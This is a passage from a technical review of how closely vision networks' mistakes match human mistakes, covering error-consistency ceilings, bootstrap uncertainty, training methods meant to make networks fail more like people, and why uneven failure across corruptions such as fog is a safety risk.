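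Their conclusion may well be right, but these numbers are weak evidence for it, because a large gap in accuracy puts a low ceiling on error consistency. People named the shape on about 78% of the cue-conflict pictures and ResNet-50 did so on 18%. With accuracies that far apart, the highest possible error consistency is only about 0.12, and ResNet-50 reached more than half of that. On edge drawings the averages were 87% for people and 14% for ResNet-50, which lowers the ceiling to about 0.05, so a score near zero was almost guaranteed. Even the least and most accurate people on the cue-conflict pictures could have reached 0.42 with each other. Much of the difference between 0.331 and 0.068 therefore reflects the gap in accuracy, which already showed that these networks favour texture.

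On silhouettes, networks that did better on ImageNet were also more consistent with people, but this could have happened only because their accuracy on silhouettes was higher. That accuracy ranged from 24% for the weakest network to 56% for the strongest, and the highest possible error consistency rises from about 0.19 to 0.59 over that range.

The ordinary photographs should be a fairer test, since people and networks both scored about 96% on them. The more accurate networks were less consistent with people on these photographs, but with only two people and so few mistakes, this isn't strong evidence either. Near 100% accuracy, even a small difference in accuracy also sharply lowers the highest possible consistency. For example, a network that scores 98% can reach only about 0.66 with a person who scores 96%.

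The evidence is stronger that the networks made the same mistakes as one another. On all three kinds of altered picture, two networks agreed more than two people did. The highest agreement, 0.793, was between DenseNet-121 and ResNet-18, which have different designs and 121 and 18 layers. Their accuracies were close, so the comparison is fair. Because the networks' mistakes overlap, a second network of this kind makes a poor backup for the first.

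Geirhos and colleagues also tested CORnet-S, a network with feedback loops designed to resemble the visual system of primates. It led Brain-Score, a public ranking of models by similarity to the brain. On the cue-conflict pictures, its error consistency was 0.066 with people and 0.711 with ResNet-50, which has no feedback loops. Testing one network isn't enough to determine whether feedback matters, but CORnet-S predicted the activity of brain cells unusually well, and its mistakes were still no more like people's than an ordinary network's were.

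### More data, and sometimes more human mistakes

In 2021 Geirhos and colleagues calculated error consistency for 52 models on their 17 sets of altered images. They compared each model with each person in each condition, then averaged over people, conditions and sets. Here are the results for six of the models.

| Model | Training images | Accuracy | Observed agreement with people | Error consistency with people |
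|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy Student | 300 million | 82.9% | 0.764 | 0.169 |
| CLIP | 400 million | 70.8% | 0.758 | 0.281 |
| SWSL (ResNeXt-101) | 940 million | 69.8% | 0.752 | 0.237 |
| BiT-M (ResNet-101) | 14 million | 67.2% | 0.733 | 0.252 |
| ResNet-50 | about 1 million | 55.9% | 0.665 | 0.208 |
| AlexNet | about 1 million | 43.4% | 0.597 | 0.165 |

CLIP had the highest error consistency of all 52 models, but people still agreed with one another more than CLIP agreed with them. Noisy Student had the highest observed agreement with people, mainly because both were usually right, but only seven models had a lower error consistency, which corrects for chance agreement.

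The overall averages hide two different patterns, which Geirhos and colleagues called "partial failure, partial success". On the 12 datasets where the best models beat people, more accurate models did not make mistakes that were more humanlike, but on the five where people were still ahead, a model's accuracy almost perfectly predicted its error consistency with people.

The ceiling alone would produce a similar split, because it rises as a less accurate model improves towards human accuracy and falls as the model improves beyond it.

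The study's measure of accuracy difference implies that CLIP's accuracy typically differed from a person's by about 15 percentage points in a given condition, and Noisy Student's by about 20. If a person scores 72%, which is close to the human average, a model 15 points more accurate could reach an error consistency of roughly 0.56 at most, and a model 20 points more accurate could reach 0.37. Noisy Student's low score may therefore be partly due to its higher accuracy. But CLIP's 0.281 is only about half its rough maximum, so a difference in accuracy probably can't explain everything that separates CLIP from people.

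The five adversarially trained networks are a useful check because they all share the ResNet-50 architecture. From the weakest to the strongest adversarial training, accuracy on the altered images fell from 54.5% to 50.1%, while error consistency with people rose from 0.178 to 0.240. The networks were already less accurate than people, so losing accuracy would tend to lower the highest error consistency they could reach. Evidently, a network's mistakes can become more like people's even as it makes more of them.

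On sketches, CLIP and SWSL made mistakes more like people's than like those of standard networks, which Geirhos and colleagues had not found in any earlier model. The amount of training data can't fully explain why CLIP was different, because Noisy Student had nearly as much. Better labels didn't seem to explain it either. When the team relabelled ImageNet with CLIP's answers and trained a ResNet-50 on the result, the network was not much more accurate on altered images or closer to people. A version of CLIP with a ResNet-50 as its image model also did poorly. CLIP's advantage seems to have come from combining its training on images and text with a vision transformer.

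### Same training pictures, same mistakes

If networks learn whatever shortcuts their training pictures offer, two networks with different designs should make similar mistakes after training on the same pictures. Geirhos and colleagues tested this by comparing a standard ResNet-50 with four other networks. Three were trained on ordinary ImageNet photographs, and the fourth was another ResNet-50 trained on the repainted ones. The table gives the error consistency of each with the standard ResNet-50.

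| Compared with ResNet-50 | Sketches | Repainted photographs | Edge drawings | Silhouettes | Cue conflicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 0.74 | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.59 |
| Vision transformer (ViT-S) | 0.67 | 0.43 | 0.41 | 0.68 | 0.48 |
| ResNet-50 trained on repainted photographs | 0.44 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.67 | 0.27 |
| BagNet limited to 9-by-9-pixel patches | 0.31 | 0.17 | 0.32 | 0.14 | 0.44 |

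On every image set, VGG-16 and the vision transformer were more consistent with ResNet-50 than a second ResNet-50 trained on different pictures was, though the difference was small on silhouettes. The BagNet, which can't use the relations between distant parts of an image, was less consistent with ResNet-50 than the vision transformer was. Flexible networks may therefore come to use much the same cues when the pictures allow it, and a network that can't use some of those cues makes different mistakes.

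This supports the idea that training pictures matter more than architecture, but the ceiling again complicates the comparison. The twin network was trained on repainted photographs, so it was probably much more accurate on them than the standard network, and 0.09 may be close to the highest value it could have reached. Silhouettes may be the fairer comparison, and the training pictures made little difference there.

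In a statistical model of all 52 networks, training set size, architecture and training objective together accounted for about half of the variation in error consistency with people. Training on more than ImageNet had the clearest effect. The networks also differed in many other ways, so this is only a correlation.

The ceiling on error consistency also matters for newer models. Li and colleagues used the measure for LAION-C, where EVA02-L averaged 93.6% on Luminance Checkerboard and people averaged 53.1%. At those accuracies, error consistency can't exceed about 0.14, so a low value would be almost uninformative. On Mosaic, where the averages were 53.6% and 50.8%, the ceiling is about 0.94, and a low value would be good evidence that the model and people make different mistakes.

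### Rankings that change with difficulty

In 2026 Xu and colleagues asked whether the models that are most human-like on slightly damaged images are also the most human-like on badly damaged ones. They tested 31 models on 14 of the 17 sets from 2021, using the same human answers. Thirteen of the models were convolutional networks and nine were vision-language models. They classed the other nine as vision transformers, although one, EfficientNet, is a convolutional design.

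Xu and colleagues first compared people with each other. In the near regime, error consistency between people was about the same for every corruption. They suggest that mild damage mostly causes errors on images that were already close to ambiguous. People also often chose the same wrong label, as if the damage had misled them in the same way. As the damage got worse, people agreed less about which images were hard, and misclassification agreement fell even faster.

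The two measures sometimes differed sharply. Under very low contrast, people recognised largely the same images but gave different wrong answers to the rest. That makes sense if a picture is either just visible or too faint to suggest anything. Under one type of eidolon, people missed different images, but when two of them missed the same one, they tended to mistake it for the same thing.

To rank the models, Xu and colleagues chose one condition for each corruption in each regime. They averaged a model's error consistency and misclassification agreement with people, then divided by the same average for pairs of people:

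alignment ratio = model–human average ÷ human–human average

A ratio of 0.5 means the model agreed with people half as much as people agreed with each other. The model's final score in a regime is its mean ratio across the chosen conditions.

Vision-language models did well in both regimes. In the near regime, convolutional networks also ranked above vision transformers, but in the far regime, vision transformers ranked above convolutional networks and matched the vision-language models. One sentence in the paper's introduction reverses the order of convolutional networks and vision transformers, but the abstract, results and discussion all match the order given here.

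The convolutional networks' error consistency with people fell steeply, to close to zero under far-regime blur and noise, and they rarely chose the same wrong labels as people under any corruption. CLIP versions with convolutional image encoders were also more human-like in the near regime than in the far one. These versions learned from images and text, as the other CLIP versions did, so architecture may partly explain the decline.

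Training is still a serious alternative explanation. All 13 convolutional networks were trained only on ImageNet, whereas the vision-language models learned from far more images. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell how much of the difference between families comes from training. They also didn't test any current frontier system. Their vision-language models are versions of CLIP and BLIP, designs from 2021 and 2022, so their results don't show how the general-purpose models of 2026 compare with people.

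No model came close to a ratio of 1. Xu and colleagues describe agreement between people as an upper limit for models. It is a useful benchmark, but a model could in principle exceed it, so a ratio of 1 would not mean that a model had captured everything people share. Suppose each person copies a common set of results on a random 58% of the images and otherwise succeeds or fails at random, with the same overall accuracy. The error consistency between two people would then be 0.58 × 0.58, or about 0.34, roughly the value on the cue-conflict pictures. A model that reproduced the common results exactly would score 0.58 with each person, because it would add no random results of its own.

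### How much of this is noise?

When error consistency depends on a few shared mistakes, changing a few images can change it a lot. Klein and colleagues used bootstrapping to estimate how much. If two observers have classified 400 images, the method draws 400 of them at random, allowing repeats, and recalculates error consistency. After many repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form an interval that shows how much the value might have differed with another sample of similar images.

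Earlier studies had often reported error consistency without a confidence interval. In simulations with a true value of 0.5, the interval was about 0.2 wide at 400 images, so a measured 0.5 could reflect a true value anywhere from about 0.4 to 0.6. Klein and colleagues point out that 0.2 is roughly the size of the difference between people and models in the 2021 study. Intervals are widest at a true value of 0.5, but they are also wide when observers are nearly always right or nearly always wrong. With few images, the measure is also too low on average in these cases, because in some samples one observer makes no mistakes, which gives a score of 0.

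The 2021 conditions contained between 160 and 640 images each. The interval's width is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of images, so an interval 0.2 wide at 400 images would be about 0.3 wide at 160. Klein and colleagues recommend at least 1,000 trials per observer, with accuracy around 75% and no higher than 90%. Even 1,000 trials would leave an interval about 0.13 wide in the simulated case.

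Averaging over many conditions makes the overall scores more reliable. Klein and colleagues repeated the whole 2021 calculation on 10,000 bootstrap samples, and people remained more consistent with each other than with any model. This gap is therefore very unlikely to be due to chance in which images the experimenters used. Bootstrapping can't rule out that differences in accuracy cause part of the gap, because those differences remain in every sample.

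The order of the models was less certain. Each model's interval overlapped those of its neighbours, so models close together in the ranking often can't be told apart. Models far apart usually stay in the same order, though, and the rankings from the repeated calculations had an average correlation (Kendall's tau) of 0.88 with the original one. Tau is the share of pairs that keep their order minus the share that switch, so if there are no ties, a value of 0.88 means that about 94% of pairs keep their order, not 88% as Klein and colleagues interpret it.

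They found a similar problem in Brain-Score, which uses the same human data. A version of CLIP ranked first, but any of the other models in the top ten could have been second. This result is less certain because the team did not have those models' individual answers and had to simulate them from the published scores and an assumed accuracy.

Klein and colleagues say their method resamples images but not people. Most conditions had only four participants, and a different four might have found different images hard, so the intervals are probably too narrow.

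### What does this mean for the 2026 rankings?

The rankings by Xu and colleagues use the same human answers as the 2021 study, so they share much of its noise. They may be noisier still, because each score uses only one chosen condition per corruption and each ratio divides one uncertain number by another. Xu and colleagues show bars of one standard deviation around each model, but they did not resample the trials to see how often the models would change places. Small differences in rank between individual models are therefore weak evidence of a real difference.

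The comparisons between families are more credible because each covers at least nine models, so much of the noise in single scores should average out. Xu and colleagues found the main differences statistically significant (p < 0.01). The real uncertainty is again larger than their test implies, because the test treats each model as separate evidence even though VGG-16 and VGG-19 are nearly the same network. All the models were also compared with the same few people on the same images, so one unusual participant could shift a whole family at once.

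Differences in accuracy could also produce both halves of the reversal between convolutional networks and vision transformers. Xu and colleagues note that vision transformers often had high accuracy in the near regime despite their low alignment. If a person scores 80%, a transformer that scores 95% can't exceed 0.35, while a convolutional network that also scores 80% could in principle reach 1. If in the far regime the person scores 50%, the transformer 45% and the convolutional network 10%, the ceilings are 0.90 for the transformer and 0.20 for the convolutional network. These invented accuracies show that the ranking could reverse even if neither network's mistakes became more or less human. Dividing by the agreement between people doesn't correct for this, because the same human figure applies to both networks.

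Misclassification agreement offers some independent evidence because it compares wrong labels only on images that both observers missed. In the far regime, the convolutional networks scored very low under every corruption, so their mistakes seem to have become less human there. In the near regime, they scored higher than vision transformers under uniform noise, but this is one corruption out of many. The evidence for the reversal is therefore stronger in the far regime than in the near regime.

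Researchers could check much of this without testing anyone new, because the human answers and the code are public. They could resample the trials to compute confidence intervals for each family's score, and compare families only in conditions where their accuracies are similar. If convolutional networks still ranked above vision transformers in the near regime and below them in the far regime, differences in accuracy could not explain the reversal.

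## Can a network be trained to fail more as people do?

Several teams have tried to make networks behave more like people by training them on damaged pictures, on records of human judgement, or towards a different goal. Most report success, but papers often don't distinguish between higher average accuracy, more even accuracy across corruptions, and mistakes that are more like people's. One of these can improve while another gets worse. For example, Yin and colleagues' noise training raised average accuracy but lowered accuracy in fog, and adversarial training in the 2021 study made mistakes more like people's but also more frequent.

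### Blur in the training set

People see blur constantly, because only the centre of gaze is sharp and the eye needs a moment to refocus between near and far objects, but almost all training photographs are in focus. Jang and Tong (2024), in *Improved modeling of human vision by incorporating robustness to blur*, proposed that this difference makes networks rely too much on fine detail.

To test the idea, the researchers trained eight convolutional architectures from scratch on ImageNet, each in three versions. The first version was trained only on sharp pictures, and the second on mostly sharp pictures with some blur. For the third, strong-blur version, each picture was given one of five blur settings at random. One setting was no blur, so about four in five pictures were blurred. Comparing versions of the same architecture makes blur the likely cause of any difference between them.

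Jang and Tong tested the networks on ImageNet-C, extended to 19 corruptions, and found significant gains on 14 of them. The strong-blur networks did much better under every kind of blur and pixel noise, and under pixelation, elastic stretching and JPEG compression. They did not improve on low contrast, changed saturation, spatter, brightness, fog, frost or snow. The weak-blur networks improved on every corruption, but by less.

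Jang and Tong present this as a counterexample to the 2018 finding that training on one corruption hardly helps with others, and it looks like one. A likely explanation is that blur forces a network to learn coarse cues, which noise and compression leave mostly intact but fog and low contrast disturb.

The networks' errors also became more like people's. On the 17 image sets from 2021, the strong-blur networks had the highest accuracy and the highest error consistency with people, followed by the weak-blur networks. One of the 17 sets consists of blurred pictures, a distortion these networks had seen in training. The two gains are also hard to separate, because the maximum possible error consistency rises as a less accurate network approaches human accuracy.

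A network's errors can become more human without further training. *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* (2026) calls Jang and Tong's gain in error consistency modest, and reports that blurring the test pictures before giving them to an existing classifier raises error consistency for most models. The team also searched for the filter that would raise it most, and found a blur. They suggest that the filter removes detail that people can't make out in a brief exposure either. That is plausible, since the participants in 2021 saw small pictures from a distance. If so, part of the difference in error consistency comes mainly from how much of the picture each observer receives, rather than from how they recognise objects. A filter also discards information, which could reduce accuracy in a task that depends on small print or fine cracks.

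Tolerance of blur doesn't make a network human-like in other respects. *Does training with blurred images bring convolutional neural networks closer to humans* describes an AlexNet trained on equal numbers of sharp and blurred pictures. It came close to human accuracy over a wide range of blur, although it had trained on only one strength of blur. But it remained worse than people on pictures filtered to keep only a narrow band of fine detail. Covering half of a picture with grey tiles hardly affects people, but the network did no better on such pictures than a standard AlexNet.

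The order of training also mattered. A network trained on blurred pictures first and sharp ones last, in imitation of infant vision, gained almost no tolerance of blur. Imitating more of how infant vision develops may work better. *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision* (2025) reports greater resistance to corruptions and attacks when sharpness, contrast sensitivity and colour all mature during training. *Learning to See Through a Baby's Eyes* (2025) reports more robustness to corruptions from a similar scheme applied to video.

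### Is blur better than noise?

In the conference abstract *Better Models Through Worse Images*, Parde, Zhao and Tong (2026) directly compared several kinds of damage. They trained AlexNet and VGG-19 on sharp pictures, on blur, on two types of noise, or on simulated snow, fog and rain. To test people, they showed each picture under extreme blur or noise and gradually made it clearer until the participant could identify the category. The level of damage at that moment was the recognition threshold. A network's threshold was the strongest damage at which it still classified the picture correctly.

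Blur training improved robustness most broadly, helping with both blur and noise. Noise training helped greatly with noise and a little with blur. But the noise-trained networks' thresholds correlated best with people's, so the most broadly robust networks were not the most human-like. Training on weather helped least. The damage was apparently too mild, since networks trained on mild noise did about as poorly.

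Correlating thresholds has an advantage over error consistency because it compares which pictures are harder than others, so a network can match people closely even if it tolerates much more damage than they do. But the abstract gives no figures for the correlations. The comparison with people also covers only blur and noise, so it can't show whether any network's performance became more even across a wide range of corruptions.

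### Using the same parts of the picture

Another approach is to train on data from people. *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans* (Fel, Felipe and colleagues, 2022) used an online game called ClickMe, in which players click on the parts of a photograph that they think will help a partner recognise the object. Averaging the clicks gives a map of which parts matter to people, and the game had produced maps for nearly 200,000 ImageNet pictures. To make a similar map for a network, the researchers calculated how much a small change in each pixel would alter its output.

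They scored each network by the correlation between its maps and people's, as a percentage of the correlation between maps from different groups of people. The best of 84 existing networks scored 38%. The average human map, which mostly marks the centre of the picture, outscored half of the networks even though it is the same for every photograph. Above a certain accuracy on ImageNet, more accurate networks tended to have maps less like people's.

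Fel and colleagues then added a penalty to ordinary training:

total loss = classification loss + *λ* × mismatch between the network's map and people's map

The number *λ* sets how much the maps count. The method compares the maps at several levels of blur, so that training can correct broad differences as well as fine ones. (A further term, standard in such training, keeps the weights small.)

With this penalty, a vision transformer's score rose from 28.7% to 72.6%, and its accuracy on clean ImageNet pictures improved by about 4%, so making a network's maps more human-like need not reduce its accuracy. The accuracy gain may have come from the team's own training recipe rather than the penalty. The team checked that the recipe alone gave normal accuracy for ResNet-50 and VGG-16, but describes no such check for the transformer.

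Fel and colleagues also showed 199 people pictures in which between 1% and 100% of the most important pixels were visible against a background of noise. Participants had 550 milliseconds to decide whether each picture contained an animal. As more pixels became visible, the retrained transformer's accuracy followed the human pattern more closely than the ordinary transformer's did. This bears on graceful degradation because it compares the shape of the decline, but it covers only one kind of damage. Their main results include no tests on blur, weather or other kinds of noise, and no measure of error consistency.

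A later experiment gives a reason not to assume that more human attention makes a network more robust. *Cognitive Alignment At No Cost* (2026) describes a vision transformer that its developers fine-tuned to make its attention more human. Its accuracy stayed the same on clean ImageNet pictures, on ImageNet-C and on ObjectNet, a separate test of unfamiliar photographs. For ImageNet-C, the data were about 243 times more probable if the tuned and untuned models were equally accurate than if they differed, which is strong evidence of no overall effect rather than just a failure to find one. The change did no harm, but the result suggests that a network can attend to pictures more as people do without coping any better with fog or noise.

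### Learning what people find similar

Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*, started from human judgements of similarity. For their main dataset, people chose the odd one out of three pictures. It contains answers from 12,340 people to 4.7 million sets of three, but covers only 1,854 pictures. To cover more pictures, the team adjusted one large model, the teacher, until its choices resembled people's. The teacher matched people's choices on 61.7% of held-back examples, and the most any model could match is about 67%, because people disagree with each other. The team then used the teacher to label sets of three ImageNet pictures and fine-tuned other models on those labels.

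Before fine-tuning, the models agreed with people on 36% to 57% of comparisons between broadly different things, depending on the model. After fine-tuning, the same models agreed on 66% to 69%. *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026) separately found a similar effect in nine such models, whose average accuracy at predicting people's choices rose from 48% to 58%. Guessing would give 33%.

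The fine-tuned models were also more accurate on unfamiliar pictures. They did better on tests that keep the broad categories but change the subgroups, as if a model learned "dog" from some breeds and then had to recognise others. They also gained up to 9.5 percentage points on ImageNet-A, a collection of unaltered photographs that models tend to get wrong. Both kinds of test are hard because of the choice of subject or scene, and neither measures how accuracy changes as a picture gets gradually noisier or blurrier.

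The method could plausibly make mistakes easier to understand. Before fine-tuning, one transformer represented lizards as similar to some plants and fruits, because of their texture, colour or background. Afterwards, it represented them as similar to other animals, so it might mistake a blurred lizard for a snake instead of a leaf. Muttenthaler and colleagues did not test this on damaged pictures, though, and a model can judge similarity well without recognising objects well. In *Extremely coarse learning objectives induce human-aligned representations in AI vision models* (2026), networks trained on about 1% of ImageNet's pictures, labelled only with broad categories, matched human similarity judgements better than a network trained on the full set with all 1,000 labels. Networks with so little training are unlikely to also be better at recognising objects through noise.

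### Between labelling pictures and modelling them

Most classifiers have a discriminative objective, which is to give the correct label a high probability, so they can use any cue that separates the labels. A generative objective is to learn which pictures are probable. A model trained this way should treat a cat with elephant skin as unlikely, even though the skin clearly suggests the label "elephant". Earlier comparisons of the two objectives usually involved models that also differed in size, architecture and training data.

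Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative*, avoided this problem with joint energy-based models, which pursue both objectives in one network. If *f(x, k)* is the score that the network gives label *k* for picture *x*, and *S(x)* is the sum of exp *f(x, k)* over all labels, then

probability of label *y* = exp *f(x, y)* ÷ *S(x)*

probability of picture *x* = *S(x)* ÷ *Z*

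where *Z* is a constant that makes the probabilities of all possible pictures add up to one. An ordinary classifier uses only the first formula, so the size of *S(x)* has no meaning in itself. The second formula turns it into a measure of how plausible the picture is. Nobody can calculate *Z* exactly, so training works by contrast. The network generates artificial pictures that it currently scores as plausible, and each update raises *S* for real pictures and lowers it for artificial ones.

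The mixing weight *α* sets the balance:

objective = (1 − *α*) × discriminative term + *α* × *r* × generative term

Here *r* rescales the generative term so that both terms have a comparable influence on the weights. Training is purely discriminative at *α* = 0 and purely generative at *α* = 1. The team trained 11 models, one at each step of 0.1, with the same architecture and pictures. They repeated this for different kinds of test and compared the models with people.

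| Comparison with people | Value of *α* at the closest match |
|---|---|
| Parts of the picture used | 0.3 |
| Judgements of how glossy a surface is | 0.5 |
| Similarity of distorted image patches | 0.6 |
| Error consistency on altered pictures | 0.5 to 0.6 |
| Spread of people's answers on ambiguous pictures | 0.8 |

The evidence that adding some generative training helps is fairly good, because the experiment changed only the objective. The evidence against purely generative training is weaker for any test that requires labels, because at *α* = 1 the part of the network that assigns labels never trains. Its answers are essentially random and its error consistency with people has to be close to zero, so the fairer comparison is with *α* = 0.9.

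Accuracy could also explain some of the peak in error consistency, since changing *α* changes how many altered pictures a model gets right. Even at the peak, these models had lower error consistency than Imagen and Stable Diffusion, two large picture generators adapted for classification. *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* attributes Imagen's high score to the blur introduced when it first shrinks pictures, not to its generative objective. Preprocessing can't explain the differences among the 11 models, because their pictures were all processed in the same way before training and testing.

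### Are human-like networks harder to attack?

Tiny changes calculated to fool a network usually have no effect on people, so we might expect a more human-like network to resist them. *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness* (Hoak, Li and McDaniel, 2025) tested this across 118 existing models, using 106 measures from Brain-Score, some based on brain recordings and others on behaviour or image tasks. Average similarity to brain recordings explained at most 13% of the variation in resistance to attack. Average similarity to human behaviour explained about 7%, and only under the weakest attack. Under stronger attacks, higher scores on many of the behavioural measures were associated with lower resistance.

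A few individual measures predicted resistance much better, especially how often a model chose shape over texture. This is only a correlation, and adversarial training is an obvious possible common cause. It makes networks both more resistant to attack and more inclined to choose shape, so a few adversarially trained networks among the 118 could produce much of the pattern. Picking the best of 106 measures also tends to exaggerate how well those measures would predict resistance in new models.

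Jang and Tong tested networks trained with strong blur. Under a weak attack, these networks classified about 20% of pictures correctly, compared with 14% for the standard networks. The training helped, but the networks were still easy to fool.

### The outcome nobody measured

The training studies reported different outcomes, and none summarised how even accuracy was across corruptions.

| Study | Average accuracy | Evenness across corruptions | Human-like errors |
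|---|---|---|---|
| Jang and Tong | Higher on ImageNet-C and the 17 altered sets | Separate results for 19 corruptions, but no measure of spread | Higher error consistency |
| Parde and colleagues | Greater tolerance of blur and noise | Not measured | Thresholds closer to people's |
| Fel and colleagues | Higher on clean pictures | Not measured | Not measured directly; more human use of image regions |
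| Muttenthaler and colleagues | Higher on new subgroups and difficult photographs | Not measured | Not measured on damaged pictures; more human similarity judgements |
| Chang Ortega and colleagues | Measured on the 17 altered sets | Separate results for each set, but no measure of spread | Highest error consistency at a mixed objective |

A network's average accuracy can rise without becoming more even across conditions. Suppose a network scores 40% under noise and 70% in fog, at settings where people score 80% on both. Training that raises the noise score to 65% narrows the gap between the two scores from 30 points to 5, while training that raises the fog score to 95% widens it to 55. The average rises by 12.5 points either way. Jang and Tong's strong-blur training raised accuracy under noise and blur but not in fog or at low contrast, so it could have narrowed or widened the gaps between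 conditions, depending on where each score began.

Researchers could test this on existing networks, since Jang and Tong have released theirs and Muttenthaler and colleagues have released their fine-tuned models. They would set the corruptions to be equally hard for people, check this with a second group of people, and compare how widely accuracy varies across corruptions in each network and its untreated counterpart. To measure error alignment, they would instead adjust the corruption strength for each network until it and its counterpart were equally accurate.

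## Why is uneven failure a safety problem?

Suppose two models classify road scenes under four corruptions, all equally common.

| | Rain | Snow | Darkness | Fog | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 75% | 75% | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Model B | 95% | 95% | 95% | 15% | 75% |

Fog can last all night, so B's mistakes in fog come close together. On a foggy night with 1,000 images to classify, A makes about 250 mistakes and B about 850. B makes only 50 on each of the other nights, so after one night in each condition both have made 1,000. An operator who can cope with 250 mistakes a night but not with 850 should choose A. The operator would have no reason to prefer either model if the corruptions came up at random, one image at a time, and every mistake did the same harm.

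A long spell of fog also weakens the common safeguard of looking again. A car's camera takes many pictures of an obstacle as the car approaches, and one correct answer may be enough to make the car brake. If there are five pictures and mistakes are independent, A has a 0.25⁵ chance, or about 0.1%, of missing the obstacle in all of them. In fog, B's chance is 0.85⁵, or about 44%. Averaged over the four conditions, B misses about 11% of obstacles in all five pictures, over a hundred times as many as A. Mistakes on successive pictures of one obstacle are not independent, so A's advantage would be smaller in practice.

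The same problem arises when many copies of a model work at once. A control room might oversee 1,000 cars and be able to help 300 at a time. If the cars are spread evenly over the four conditions, about 250 need help at any moment with either model. If fog covers all the cars and they all run B, 850 need help and 550 don't get it.

B is still the better choice if fog is rare. Its accuracy is 95 − 80*q* percent, where *q* is the share of images taken in fog, so it is more accurate than A whenever fog makes up less than a quarter of them. At 1% fog, B is right 94.2% of the time. B is also more accurate if an alarm can switch it off in fog. If a quarter of images are foggy, and the alarm detects 90% of those and never goes off otherwise, B gets about 7.6% of the remaining images wrong, compared with A's 25%, though it is out of service for over a fifth of the time. Such an alarm can't help A,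 which is equally accurate in all conditions. B is dangerous mainly when people don't know that fog is a problem or don't notice the fog.

### What the arguments assume

Real models can be almost as lopsided as B. On LAION-C, BEiT-v2-L matched people's average accuracy but scored only 12% on one of the six corruptions. There are several arguments for treating such unevenness as dangerous, and each depends on its own assumption.

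One reason is that uneven failure makes test results a poor guide to untested conditions. If a model scores between 73% and 77% on ten corruptions, an engineer can reasonably expect a similar score on an eleventh. If its scores range from 15% to 95%, the engineer can predict little about the next one. This is a problem if conditions in use differ from the tested ones in a way that affects the model's performance. The training experiments showed that a network may fail on a type of noise missing from its training or cope well with it, depending partly on how closely the training images resembled images with that noise.

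Engineers can therefore predict to some extent how a model will handle a new corruption if they know what its training set contained. With models trained on web images they often don't know, and older tests don't help much. Li and colleagues tested nine models pre-trained on the same two billion LAION images. Accuracy on LAION-C had a standard deviation of about 27 points, while the average standard deviation on other common tests of unfamiliar images was about 10. Models with similar accuracy on an old test can differ widely on a new one. Some of the extra spread may come from LAION-C's settings, which range from very easy to nearly impossible.

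Another argument is that an average, by its nature, doesn't show how badly a model does in its worst condition. This matters only if mistakes do more harm when they come together, or if the test mixes conditions in different proportions from real use, but both are common. A radiology department can catch a few mistakes a day through second readings, but probably not several hundred on the day it installs a new scanner. ImageNet-C gives fog a fifteenth of the total weight, which is far too much for a system used in a desert city and perhaps too little for one used in a fishing port.

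A third argument is that uneven failure makes it harder to set limits on a system's use. Engineers usually deal with a known weakness by restricting where and when a system may operate. In driving, the permitted conditions are called the operational design domain, which might exclude snow or speeds above 60 km/h. An operator can exclude fog only after learning that fog is a problem. Without test results, people tend to judge by their own eyesight, which can mislead them. The argument assumes that nobody has tested the condition and that no instrument can detect it. It is weak for a model whose maker has thoroughly identified its weaknesses.

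Copies of the same network also fail together when they meet the same condition at about the same time. Human drivers all see badly in thick fog too, but they differ in eyesight, caution and habit, whereas copies of a network have the same weights. Tesla's release notes of November 2026, reproduced in Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v15 rollout begins* (2026), describe one vision encoder (the part of the network that processes camera images) shared by the company's driver assistance, its robotaxis and its Optimus robots. The driver assistance alone has 1.7 million paying customers, by Elon Musk's count in Teslarati's *Tesla FSD HW3 owners got the Elon Musk answer they've waited for* (2026). These cars aren't exact copies, since the older computers have about an eighth of the newer ones' effective memory bandwidth. One advantage of sharing a network is that a single software update can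 repair every copy.

Mixing suppliers may help less than it seems, since networks of different design can still share most of their mistakes.

### Failure without a warning

B would be much safer if its confidence fell along with its accuracy, because a simple rule could then discard its answers in fog. A silent failure is one in which accuracy falls and confidence stays high. To measure the mismatch, researchers sort a model's answers into bins by confidence and calculate

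expected calibration error = sum over all bins of (share of answers in the bin) × |accuracy in the bin − average confidence in the bin|

If B reports 95% confidence on every image, all of its answers fall into one bin, and its calibration error is 0 in rain, snow and darkness, 80 points in fog and 20 points over all four conditions. An engineer who tested it without fog images would conclude that it was perfectly calibrated.

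Ovadia, Fertig and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, found a milder version of this in real networks. They compared several methods of estimating confidence on clean images, then on images with increasingly severe corruptions like those in ImageNet-C. Calibration generally worsened with severity for every method, and good calibration on clean images usually did not carry over to corrupted ones.

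Temperature scaling, one of these methods, divides a network's scores for all labels by a single number before turning them into probabilities. Engineers choose the number so that confidence matches accuracy on held-back images, which are normally clean. The number stays the same when images are foggy, so it can't adjust confidence to match the drop in accuracy. Ensembles, which average the outputs of several separately trained networks, performed best overall. Their networks tend to disagree about unfamiliar images, and averaging conflicting answers lowers the resulting confidence.

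Those were networks of the ImageNet era, and newer ones behave differently. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) studied large pre-trained vision models, including some from the EVA and BEiT families. On familiar images these models tended to be less confident than their accuracy justified, and under shift they were better calibrated than the older findings suggest. Corrections such as temperature scaling worked well on familiar images but became less reliable as the shift grew more severe, and sometimes made calibration worse. Overconfidence under shift is therefore not a fixed property of deep networks. But a model that is well calibrated on average over many shifts could still be badly calibrated in a single condition like B's fog, just as a model with good average accuracy could still be inaccurate there.

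To serve as an alarm, a model's confidence must be lower on wrong answers than on right ones, even if the numbers themselves are off. Calibration doesn't guarantee this. If A is right on 75% of images and reports 75% confidence on every one, it is perfectly calibrated, but nobody can tell which answers are wrong. General-purpose multimodal models may not report confidence at all. For example, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro gave one-word answers on LAION-C that didn't show how sure the model was.

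### Fine detail in mammograms

A person checking a model's answers might catch a silent failure if the image looked bad. Makino, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2022), in *Differences between human and machine perception in medical diagnosis*, give a reason to doubt that this check will always work. They filtered fine detail out of breast-screening images and compared the effects on radiologists and deep networks.

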